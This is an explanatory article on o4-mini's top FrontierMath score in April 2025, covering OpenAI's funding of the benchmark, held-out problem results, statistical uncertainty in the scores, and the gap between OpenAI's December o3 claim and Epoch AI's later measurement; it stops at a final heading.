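# o4-mini's top score on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, April 2025

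## The benchmark, and OpenAI's funding of it

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing AI models, made up of several hundred difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the development of AI, launched it in November 2024. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath scores for two new models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The smaller model, o4-mini, scored highest, at about 17%. The larger one, o3, scored about 10%, although in December 2024 OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25% for an earlier version. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and held most of its answers.

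OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A setting called reasoning effort (low, medium or high) controls how long they think and can greatly affect their scores. On a different test, described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, o4-mini solved 21% of one set of tasks on low effort and 42% on medium.

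### How the problems work

By late 2024 the leading models scored above 90% on older mathematics benchmarks such as GSM-8K and MATH, so those tests could barely distinguish between them. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented a much harder test. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to it, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI tested six models on the first version, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and let them write and run Python code. None solved more than 2% of the problems.

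Every problem has to be new and unpublished. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, and a model trained on a problem and its solution may be able to repeat the answer without being able to derive it. A high score on published problems could therefore reflect either skill or memory.

Each problem also has one definite answer that a program can check, which may be a whole number or a more complex object such as a matrix or an algebraic expression. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. Nobody reads a proof, so marking is fast and free of judgement calls, but a model that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets full credit.

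To limit that, the problems are meant to be "guessproof". Reviewers look for answers so large or intricate that a solver who skips the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing them. One public sample, reproduced in *Sample Problems in FrontierMath*, involves a regular polygon with 101 corners on a circle of radius 1. Each of its 4,949 diagonals is drawn with probability 0.001, so about five appear on average. These lines cut the polygon into regions, and the solver must find the expected perimeter of the region containing the centre, multiplied by a billion.

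A simulation quickly approximates the expected perimeter, but an approximation doesn't count here. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so a million random drawings give about three correct decimal places, and nine places would take about a billion billion. The exact method splits every side and diagonal into pieces at its crossing points, then multiplies each piece's length by the probability that the line it lies on is present and that no other diagonal cuts the piece off from the centre. The sum of these products is the expected perimeter. A computer can calculate this sum once someone has worked out that it gives the answer.

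FrontierMath's protection against guessing is imperfect. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes an admission in the benchmark's technical paper that, on one problem a model got right, a few simple simulations were enough for an accurate guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), however, puts the score from random guessing at about 0%.

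Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. That estimate was far too low. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers of difficulty. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The April 2025 scores cover only Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI completed Tier 4, a separate set of 50 problems, in mid-2025.

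The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 119 problems in the base set in October 2024, 180 in late November, 197 in early December and 300 on 28 February 2025. Epoch AI then made 10 of the 300 public as samples and kept the other 290 as the "private" set, on which it scores models. Although this set is hidden from the public, OpenAI can see all 290 problems.

### How the funding came out

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, which commissioned the 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI has not published the price. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the development of FrontierMath among its paid collaborations for 2024/25 but gives no sum. It also lists much larger general support from donors, such as $8.5 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in April 2025, and OpenAI as the client for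 the 2026 audit of the benchmark's data.

The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public without the company's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November 2024 launch but did not get it in time. The first four versions of the technical paper did not mention OpenAI. Permission came shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December, and that day Epoch AI posted a fifth version of the paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the solutions.

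Many of the people who had written the problems still did not know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. A contractor on the project complained about this on 18 January 2025 in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. To prevent leaks, Epoch AI had asked contributors to sign non-disclosure agreements and to keep the problems out of email and online editors such as Overleaf. The contractor believed most of them took this to mean that only Epoch AI would ever have the questions and run the test. Commenters on the post argued that some contributors thought they were helping to build a test that would warn of dangerous AI abilities, and would have declined to write problems for a company racing to create those abilities.

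Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing who the funder was and what data the funder could see, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had not systematically told contributors about the funding. Some mathematicians had heard that an AI lab was paying, but not which one.

Within days, Epoch AI published a fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. In it, Epoch AI admitted something Besiroglu's first apology had not, that the agreement left it free to tell contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why contributors weren't told OpenAI's name, but not why many of them were told nothing about the sponsorship.

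The same statement set out the terms:

- OpenAI owns all 300 problems and has the statements and solutions, with the exception of 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements.
- Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI may not show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI's competitors have no comparable access.

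Besiroglu said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the problems to train models. Readers urged him to get this in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that even a written promise would reassure him much, because he did not see how anyone would check it and because people often train on data without noticing.

The 50 problems without solutions are the held-out set, Epoch AI's main safeguard. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that this set already existed, but Epoch AI was still preparing it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, corrected the point on 19 January, according to a log that the user bruce kept on the Effective Altruism Forum. Epoch AI drew the 50 at random from the last batch of problems, which completed the 300 in February 2025. OpenAI was therefore entitled to the solution of every problem then in the benchmark when it tested o3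 in December 2024.

### Gaining from a test without training on it

A company can keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use them to shape its model. If it can run the test whenever it likes, it can use the scores to make development choices, such as which training method to use or which of several versions to keep.

Choosing the version of a model that scores highest on a test can inflate the reported score by luck alone. Suppose a developer has twenty equally good versions, each of which would solve 25% of such problems in the long run. On a test of 240 problems, chance typically moves each version's score up or down by about 2.8 points (the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 240). If the versions' luck is independent, the best score will be about five points too high on average, so the developer will report about 30%. Real versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the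 same problems, which would make the inflation smaller but not remove it.

Most of the LessWrong commenters thought instead that frequent testing, especially of small experimental models, would help OpenAI find methods that really do make models better at mathematics, and that a single score from Epoch AI for each finished model would help far less. One added that the written solutions could help in developing systems that grade a model's intermediate steps. I think this concern should be kept separate from score inflation, because if the improvement is real, the score is accurate, and the people with a grievance are the contributors who did not want to speed up AI development.

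Besiroglu replied that AI labs benefit greatly from uncontaminated test sets and that OpenAI fully supported the held-out set. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. The timing partly supports his denial, at least for the o3 of December 2024, because one commenter estimated that work on the problems had begun only around September. But McAleese's statement did not cover o4-mini, which came out in April 2025, after OpenAI had held most of the problems for months.

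Outside critics were not reassured. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the AI industry, had demanded that OpenAI disclose whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". Glazer had argued that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its results. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, answered that in a winner-take-all market a lie only has to last until the firm is ahead. He also criticised the held-out set, because OpenAI would have the statements of its 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

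Romer is right that the held-out set would not stop a company determined to cheat, since fifty solutions would cost OpenAI very little. The set is better suited to catching carelessness. If solutions slip into the training data, or if OpenAI chooses a version of a model for its score on the shared problems, the model should gain an advantage on those problems but not on the held-out ones. Real improvement in mathematics would raise both scores, so comparing them cannot settle the contributors' grievance.

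### The held-out results

Glazer promised in January 2025 that Epoch AI would test o3 on held-out problems that OpenAI had not seen. "This will be airtight," he wrote, in a comment that Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* preserved. Romer predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment. Epoch AI tested the released o3 on the full private set in April, but no separate held-out score for o3 or o4-mini appears to have been published, so the evidence from held-out problems comes from later models.

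Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from March 2026, reports that OpenAI by then had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to all but 53. Tier 4 had stronger protection because Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems.

| Problems | Number | OpenAI has statements | OpenAI has solutions | GPT-5.4 Pro solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
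| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | yes | yes | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | yes | no | 42% |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | yes | yes | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | no | no | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3, the ten-point gap is in the direction the critics feared. The standard error of a difference between two percentages, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂. With 0.52 on 237 problems and 0.42 on 53, it is about 7.5 points, mostly because the second set is small. The gap is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five. Epoch AI also reported that the difference was not statistically significant.

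That is only weak evidence against an advantage. By the usual convention, a gap counts as evidence only if it exceeds about two standard errors, or 15 points here. A real advantage would have to be about 21 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The data are consistent with no advantage and with one of 20 points.

The comparison also has a problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. Epoch AI drew the original held-out problems only from the last batch of about a hundred, while most of the shared problems are older. If the later problems were somewhat harder or easier, that difference could create a gap in scores without any misconduct, or hide a gap that misconduct had caused. Comparing the held-out problems with shared ones from the same batch would be fairer, but the result would be even noisier because each side would have only about fifty problems.

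Tier 4 suggests how much such differences in difficulty can matter. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 held out. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, from January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems but only 5 of the 28 shared ones, which Epoch AI described as "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the held-out problems. Having the solutions is unlikely to have made OpenAI's models worse, so the held-out problems are probably easier for them. If so, the comparison could miss a modest advantage on the shared problems. It does show that these models can solve research-level problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. Romer's scheme of hiring mathematicians would also not work without the problem statements.

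None of these models is o4-mini, and a clean result for a 2026 model is weak evidence of how OpenAI chose between versions in early 2025. Even the missing score could have revealed only a large advantage on the shared problems. At a success rate of 17%, the standard error of the gap between 237 shared and 53 held-out problems is about 5.7 percentage points, so only a gap of 11 points or more could have been distinguished from luck. O4-mini would have had to solve roughly 19% of the shared problems and 8% of the held-out ones to show such a gap.

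## What Epoch AI measured in April 2025

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together on 16 April 2025, two days before Epoch AI published its scores. OpenAI (2025) called o3 its most powerful reasoning model and o4-mini a smaller model designed for fast, cheap reasoning. The number in each name marks the generation, so o4-mini is the successor to o3-mini, released in January 2025, rather than a reduced version of o3. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train both models to use tools, including a Python interpreter.

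On some tests o3 was clearly stronger, though it cost far more to run. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compared the two on abstract visual puzzles. At medium effort, o3 solved 53% of the easier set and o4-mini 42%. On the harder set, where both scored under 3%, each task cost $2.52 with o3 and $0.23 with o4-mini. In mathematics, the smaller o4-mini did about as well as o3. OpenAI described o4-mini as the best model yet tested on AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers. With Python available, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 competition and o3 scored 98.4%. Those scores are too close to the maximum to show much about which model was better, whereas FrontierMath left far more room for a difference.

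### One problem from start to finish

Epoch AI ran the models in its own scaffold, the software that gives a model the problem, runs the code the model writes and collects its answer. Along with the problem, the model receives the type of answer required, such as a whole number, and a page of instructions in which Epoch AI recommends making a plan first, summarising progress and checking the answer before submitting it.

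The model can reason in text and run as many Python programs as its budget allows. It has libraries for exact algebra, high-precision arithmetic and graph theory, but no web search. Nothing carries over from one program to the next, so the model has to redefine its variables each time, and it receives only what the program prints. Each program can run for at most 30 seconds.

That limit rules out many brute-force methods. In a regular polygon with an odd number of sides, no three diagonals cross at the same interior point. The 4,949 diagonals here therefore have 4,082,925 separate crossings, which cut them into about 8.2 million pieces. A simple Python program that computed a probability for each piece could easily run out of time. But rotating the polygon carries each diagonal onto 100 others, so the program needs only one diagonal of each of the 49 lengths, which reduces the total to a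 manageable 81,000 or so pieces.

The model ends by submitting a function called answer(), which can contain the final number or calculate it, again within 30 seconds. Submitting nothing scores zero, like a wrong answer.

The model also has a token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write for each problem, counted in word fragments called tokens. In April 2025 the budget was 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Epoch AI raised it to 1,000,000 that November, and the prompt now on its site gives the higher limit. Under the current rules, a model that reaches 660,000 tokens must submit an answer in its next message, and the conversation ends immediately if it passes 1,000,000. If Epoch AI raised both thresholds by the same factor, models in April had to answer at 66,000 tokens.

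Even the larger budget is small compared with those in some later research. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes experiments with 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, in which a model could also revise and resubmit its answer up to 999 times. The April scores therefore measure how the models performed in one fairly short attempt.

The scores are independent in that Epoch AI designed the procedure, ran the models and graded the answers. However, OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see them. Epoch AI publishes complete logs of models, including o4-mini at high effort, working on the ten public problems, so outsiders can check the procedure. The scores come from the 290 private problems, which means outsiders cannot check them in the same way.

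### The scores

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported the ranking for the news site TechRepublic. OpenAI's o4-mini ranked first, followed by o3-mini and then o3. The models below them were the older o1, xAI's Grok-3 mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 16,000 tokens for thinking, Grok-3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000.

o4-mini scored 17% at high reasoning effort, with a standard error of about two points, which Crouse reported as "between 15% and 19%". This range is easy to misread as the results of two different settings, and o4-mini coincidentally also scored 19% at medium effort. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the medium-effort score and treats o4-mini at that setting as the best system on the benchmark at the time.

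| Model | Reasoning effort | Score | Problems solved, of 290 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | medium | 19% | about 55 | 2.3 points |
| o4-mini | high | 17% | about 50 | 2.2 points |
| o3-mini | high | 11% | about 32 | 1.8 points |
| o3 | not stated | 10% | about 29 | 1.8 points |

Crouse gives only the rounded 10% for o3, without saying which effort setting produced it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, has separate entries for the April o3 at low, medium and high effort. If o3 ran at a lower setting than o4-mini, the two scores are not fully comparable.

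Crouse's list doesn't include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong competitor. When Epoch AI tested a June 2025 version of it, the model scored 10%, but connection errors kept it from completing 21 of the 290 problems, which counted as wrong. Solving all 21 would have raised its score to only about 17%, so o4-mini would probably still have ranked first in April if Gemini had been included.

A score of 17% does not mean that o4-mini could do research-level mathematics, because about 20% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 are at roughly undergraduate level, and a model could solve 50 problems without solving any of the hardest ones. A competition that Epoch AI held at MIT gives some evidence about which problems o4-mini could solve. Around forty strong students and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved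 19% of them, and at least one team solved each of about 35%. O4-mini, at medium effort, solved five (22%), taking about 5 to 20 minutes per problem. About four of those five were among the eight problems that needed no more than an undergraduate background.

### Could the lead be luck?

The standard errors in the table are calculated as if the 290 problems were a random sample from a much larger set of similar problems. For o4-mini at high effort, the standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83/290), or 2.2 percentage points.

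o4-mini led o3 by about 21 problems, or 7 points, which is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference (about 2.8 points). If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 80. The medium-effort run led o3 by about 3 standard errors. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, though the true difference could easily be 3 points or 11.

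The evidence that o4-mini beat o3-mini is weaker. Their scores differ by 6 points, or about 2.1 standard errors, which only just passes the usual threshold of two. We can infer almost nothing from the order of o3-mini and o3, because they were only about three problems apart.

The difference between o4-mini's two settings could also be chance. Medium effort beat high effort by about six problems, or roughly 0.6 standard errors, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than half the time. So the scores don't show whether thinking longer made o4-mini better or worse.

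Epoch AI later collected 20 runs of o4-mini, and the model had solved 33% of the problems at least once, far more than in either of the single runs above. It solved many problems on some attempts but not on others, so the result of a single attempt depends partly on luck.

### A sharper comparison

Both models took the same test, so an unusually easy set of problems would have raised both scores. The calculation above ignores this and treats the tests as separate. Comparing the models problem by problem removes much of this shared luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers use this method and publish the paired differences along with the scores.

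Suppose o4-mini alone solved b problems and o3 alone solved c. Problems that both solved or both failed don't help show which model is better. The standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. O4-mini's lead means b − c is about 21, but b + c depends on how many problems both models solved. The table gives three possibilities, assuming that o4-mini solved 50 problems and o3 solved 29.

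| Solved by both | Only o4-mini | Only o3 | Standard error | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 24 | 2.8 points | about 2.5 standard errors |
| 20 | 30 | 9 | 2.1 points | about 3.5 standard errors |
| 29 | 21 | 0 | 1.5 points | nearly 5 standard errors |

If o3's and o4-mini's successes were independent, the expected overlap would be five problems. The real overlap was probably much larger. Epoch AI sorted its accumulated runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that of the 165 problems solved at least once, 140 were solved by two or more groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini solved exactly the same five of the 23 competition problems. If o3 and o4-mini overlapped to a similar degree, the evidence that o4-mini did better is stronger than the separate scores suggest.

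Running each model several times would help further by averaging out random variation between attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

### How a smaller model could come first

If the lead was real, its cause is still unknown. OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't obviously explain it, since both models were OpenAI's. A simpler possibility is that the newer small model was better at mathematics that ends in a single checkable answer, which would fit its results elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* combined results from several school and university-run competitions, on which o4-mini at high effort had tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro for the best score, 85%, before Grok 4 reached 88%. OpenAI did not own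 those problems, so o4-mini's strength in mathematics was not limited to a benchmark the company had paid for.

The result is surprising because small models usually know less. In its technical report on the two models, OpenAI noted that o4-mini did worse than o1 and o3 on questions about people, and said this was expected of a smaller model. According to Epoch AI's *o4-mini*, the model answered 20% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, while o1 answered 41%. Yet o4-mini beat o1 on FrontierMath. Perhaps the problems that models could solve in early 2025 depended more on careful reasoning and calculation than on knowing obscure theorems. The competition result supports this only weakly, because Epoch AI had deliberately chosen problems that needed less background knowledge.

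Another possibility is that the 100,000-token limit cut o3's reasoning short. A model that uses more tokens to reason would lose more from this limit, and o3 needed only about 21 more correct answers to match o4-mini.

Later tests of GPT-5, a successor to o3 and o4-mini, give a rough idea of how much the token limit could lower a score. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 at medium effort went over the 100,000-token budget on 3% of the problems, or about nine. With ten times the budget, its score rose from 25% to 29%, a gain of about 12 problems. The problems it had failed to finish can't account for the whole gain. The rest may have been luck, or the larger budget may have helped on problems where GPT-5 had previously had to submit an answer early. If o3 lost about as much as GPT-5, the budget would explain roughly half of the gap between o3 and o4-mini, provided that o4-mini lost nothing.

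But the budget may have hurt o4-mini just as much. In ARC Prize's tests at high effort, o3 returned an answer on only 37 of 100 puzzles and o4-mini on 29, so the smaller model also had many long or failed runs. The answers that took longest were also wrong more often, which suggests that many of the unfinished attempts would have failed anyway. ARC Prize used different tasks and limits, so its results cannot rule out the budget as a cause of the FrontierMath gap. A count of the FrontierMath problems on which each model reached its limit would be much better evidence. If o3 hit the limit on fewer than 21 problems, including those where it had to answer early, the budget could not account for the whole gap.

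## Why OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10% for o3 differ

OpenAI previewed o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024, four months before releasing it. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath, but that "with o3 in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%". BusinessGhana reposted the TechCrunch article that quotes him. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, not to train. A developer can increase it by letting the model think for longer, or by running the model many times and combining the answers. Chen did not say which method OpenAI had used, or how much computation.

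OpenAI's chart also showed a second, much lower score for o3. The lighter part of the bar reached 25.2% and the darker part reached about 7%. OpenAI did not explain either shade.

The lower score, 7%, is compatible with Epoch AI's April result of 10%. FrontierMath probably contained 180 problems when OpenAI ran its test, and Epoch AI used 290, so the two scores differ by only about 1.2 standard errors. The higher score, 25.2%, is about 15 percentage points above Epoch AI's. The standard error of that difference is √(0.252 × 0.748/180 + 0.10 × 0.90/290), or 3.7 percentage points, so the gap is slightly more than four standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 20,000 tries.

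If both shades show the same model on the same problems, as seems likely, then the way OpenAI ran o3 more than tripled its score. Epoch AI, which took no part in OpenAI's runs, suggested three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute or a different set of problems. The released o3 may also have been a weaker model than the one OpenAI previewed, or OpenAI's access to the problems may have helped it in December.

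### The same gap with o3-mini

A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported in its release announcement of 31 January that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when prompted to use Python. OpenAI called the numbers provisional, and its chart showed only the score without tools. Epoch AI got 11% from o3-mini at high effort with a scaffold that also provided Python, so access to Python cannot fully explain the gap.

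In the comments on Matolcsi's *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025), Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI did not know exactly what the higher scores meant. Glazer thought they might reflect some combination of extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting, and he was fairly sure the public could not get such performance from the model.

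However, Glazer had read the model's extremely long reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run. The model questioned its own steps, caught many of its errors and tried other approaches until it settled on a solution. This is the best direct evidence about how OpenAI obtained its high scores, although it concerns o3-mini rather than o3.

### A different model with the same name

The o3 that OpenAI released in April was not the model it had previewed in December. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version (it calls this o3-preview) on its visual puzzles, reported that OpenAI had confirmed this. The released model could also process images and was tuned for chat and other products, but users could not give it as much test-time compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released model had a different architecture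 and was smaller overall.

Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had also said in a livestream the week of the release that the new version of o3 was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, so its benchmark results might differ from those in December. He still thought it was a much better model.

On ARC Prize's easier set of puzzles, o3-preview scored 76% with its lower compute setting and 88% with its higher one. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. This drop doesn't measure how much mathematical ability the model lost, because part of the drop could come from less practice on the puzzles or less time to solve them. OpenAI had included many of ARC Prize's public puzzles in o3-preview's training, and said it had not trained the released model on them directly. The two models also ran with different amounts of compute.

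A gap this large doesn't require a change of model either. OpenAI's announcement releasing o3-mini gave the model's score as 32%, but Epoch AI measured 11%. One commenter on Matolcsi's post suspected that OpenAI had reported its best internal version there too, but the announcement doesn't mention one.

### How much more computation could buy

OpenAI has not published how many tokens it used on FrontierMath in December. It did let ARC Prize publish the token counts for the puzzles OpenAI presented the same day, which suggest how many tokens an aggressive setting could use.

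ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two settings, one with 6 samples per puzzle and one with 1,024, which used about 172 times as much compute. On the 100 puzzles of the main test, o3-preview generated 33.5 million tokens at the lower setting and 5.7 billion at the higher, which works out to about 56,000 tokens per sample at both. So OpenAI ran the model more times on each puzzle without letting it think longer each time. The higher setting used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, 570 times the limit of 100,000 that Epoch AI set for each FrontierMath problem in April.

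One way to use so many samples is majority voting, in which the developer asks the model the same question many times and submits the most common answer. OpenAI did this with 64 samples for some scores in its o3-mini announcement, though on a different mathematics test. The method suits FrontierMath because the answers are exact and often very large, so two wrong attempts should seldom agree. If a model solved a problem on one attempt in ten and made a different mistake each time it failed, 64 attempts would produce the right answer about six times and each wrong answer once, so the vote would usually pick the right answer. In practice, a model often repeats the same mistake, which makes voting less effective.

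Epoch AI's 20 runs of o4-mini show there was room for such a gain. A perfect method of choosing among the 20 answers to each problem would have scored 33%, nearly double a single run's score.

Compute alone could account for most of the o3 gap, by a rough calculation. On ARC Prize's puzzles, multiplying compute by 172 raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. GPT-5 gained about 4 points on FrontierMath when Epoch AI gave it ten times the token budget. At 4 to 5 points per tenfold increase, 570 times as much compute would add about 11 to 15 points. But neither rate comes from o3 on FrontierMath, and the gains might not continue at the same pace.

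### Harder problems

OpenAI probably tested o3 on the November 2024 version of FrontierMath, which had 180 problems. By the time Epoch AI tested o3 in April, the benchmark had grown to 290 problems, and Epoch AI used all of them. The added problems were harder on average because a larger share of them came from Tier 3, which Epoch AI describes as roughly research level.

| Tier | November 2024 | February 2025 |
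|---|---|---|
| 1, roughly undergraduate | 25% | 20% |
| 2, roughly graduate | 50% | 40% |
| 3, roughly research level | 25% | 40% |

To estimate the effect of this change, we can use OpenAI's o3-mini scores, which it reported as about 32% overall and 28% on Tier 3. If Tier 3 made up a quarter of the problems, the success rate on Tiers 1 and 2 together must have been (32 − 0.25 × 28)/0.75, or 33.3%. With the new mix, the overall score would be 0.40 × 28 + 0.60 × 33.3, or about 31%. The new mix therefore explains about one point of the 21-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3-mini.

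This example assumes that OpenAI used the November version, that its two rounded figures are accurate, and that the new problems in each tier were as hard for the model as the old ones. Separate success rates for Tiers 1 and 2 are unnecessary because both versions had twice as many Tier 2 problems as Tier 1 problems.

The nearly equal scores across tiers may be unusual. Epoch AI found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3, and a model like that would lose more from the new mix. In the worst case, a model that solves no Tier 3 problems would lose a fifth of its score, because Tier 1 and 2 problems fell from 75% to 60% of the set. That would reduce OpenAI's 25.2% for o3 to about 20%, still twice what Epoch AI measured.

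The new problems may also have been harder than the old ones in the same tier, but that could not easily explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If Epoch AI kept those problems in the larger set, a model that solved all 45 and none of the new ones would have scored about 16% in April. Even if the ten problems that Epoch AI had made public were all among the 45, solving the other 35 would have given a score of 12%. Epoch AI's 10% corresponds to about 29 problems, so under these assumptions the released o3 must have failed on some of the old problems that OpenAI counted as solved in December.

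Errors in the problems are unlikely to have caused the gap either. Both tests used the benchmark before Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026, so faulty problems would have affected both.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI's access to the solutions doesn't explain the gap very well, though critics suspected that it had raised o3's December score. Epoch AI's April test probably included most of the same problems, so if o3 had learned the answers in training, it should have had an advantage there too, unless OpenAI lost that advantage when it made the released version.

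Access to the problems could have raised o3's score only in OpenAI's test. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* asked whether OpenAI had used the problems to check a model that grades each step of a solution. OpenAI could have used such a grader to choose the best of many attempts. The grader would then have been part of OpenAI's scaffold, and Epoch AI would not have had it in April, so a better scaffold and access to the problems would be the same explanation.

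There is no direct evidence that this happened, and OpenAI's Nat McAleese denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. The held-out results don't show how OpenAI chose its own scaffold in 2024, because they come from later models run in Epoch AI's scaffold.

### What OpenAI reported later

OpenAI published lower scores for o3 twice in the summer of 2025. The first time was on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run programs on its own virtual computer. ChatGPT agent scored 27.4% on FrontierMath, and the accompanying chart showed 19.3% for o4-mini and 10.3% for o3. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT agent to automate multistep browser tasks* (2025) repeats the o4-mini and o3 scores, misprinting o3 as "o4", and describes the comparison as an internal test.

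According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), Epoch AI ran and graded both older models, with Python and a limit of 100,000 tokens. The July scores are therefore not a second measurement by OpenAI, but they show that OpenAI was willing to publish Epoch AI's figure for o3 next to its own new result.

OpenAI published different FrontierMath scores on 7 August 2025, in a table in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*. The scores are all at high effort and "with python tool only".

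| Model | Epoch AI, April | OpenAI's July chart, run by Epoch AI | OpenAI's August table |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| o4-mini | 17% (high), 19% (medium) | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5 | not yet released | not yet released | 26.3% |

The August table does not show who ran the tests, how many tokens the models could use or which problems they received. If they received the same 290 problems, the rise in o3's score from 10.3% to 15.8% is about two standard errors. Chance could explain the rise, as could a higher effort setting or a larger token budget than in April. The o4-mini scores are close enough to Epoch AI's that chance could explain the difference. But o4-mini no longer leads o3, which weakens the case that the smaller model was really better at mathematics.

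Even in OpenAI's own figures, the released o3 at high effort scored about nine points below the December result, so Epoch AI's scaffold cannot be the only reason for the gap. o4-mini also scored less than half of the 32% that OpenAI had reported for its predecessor, o3-mini, also at high effort and with Python. o4-mini is unlikely to have been so much worse at mathematics than the model it replaced, so OpenAI probably ran o3-mini in January with far more computation or a much better scaffold than "high effort with Python" suggests.

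Of the five explanations, heavier test-time compute has the best support, because Chen said OpenAI had used it and the December chart included both a low and a high score. A stronger scaffold is also likely, though the only evidence for it is the o3-mini case. The model did change, but nobody has measured how that affected the FrontierMath score. The harder problems probably lowered o3's score by one to five points. An advantage from OpenAI's access is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it. Running o3-preview in Epoch AI's scaffold would separate the effect of the model from that of the method, but only OpenAI could arrange that.

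### Whether the claim misled

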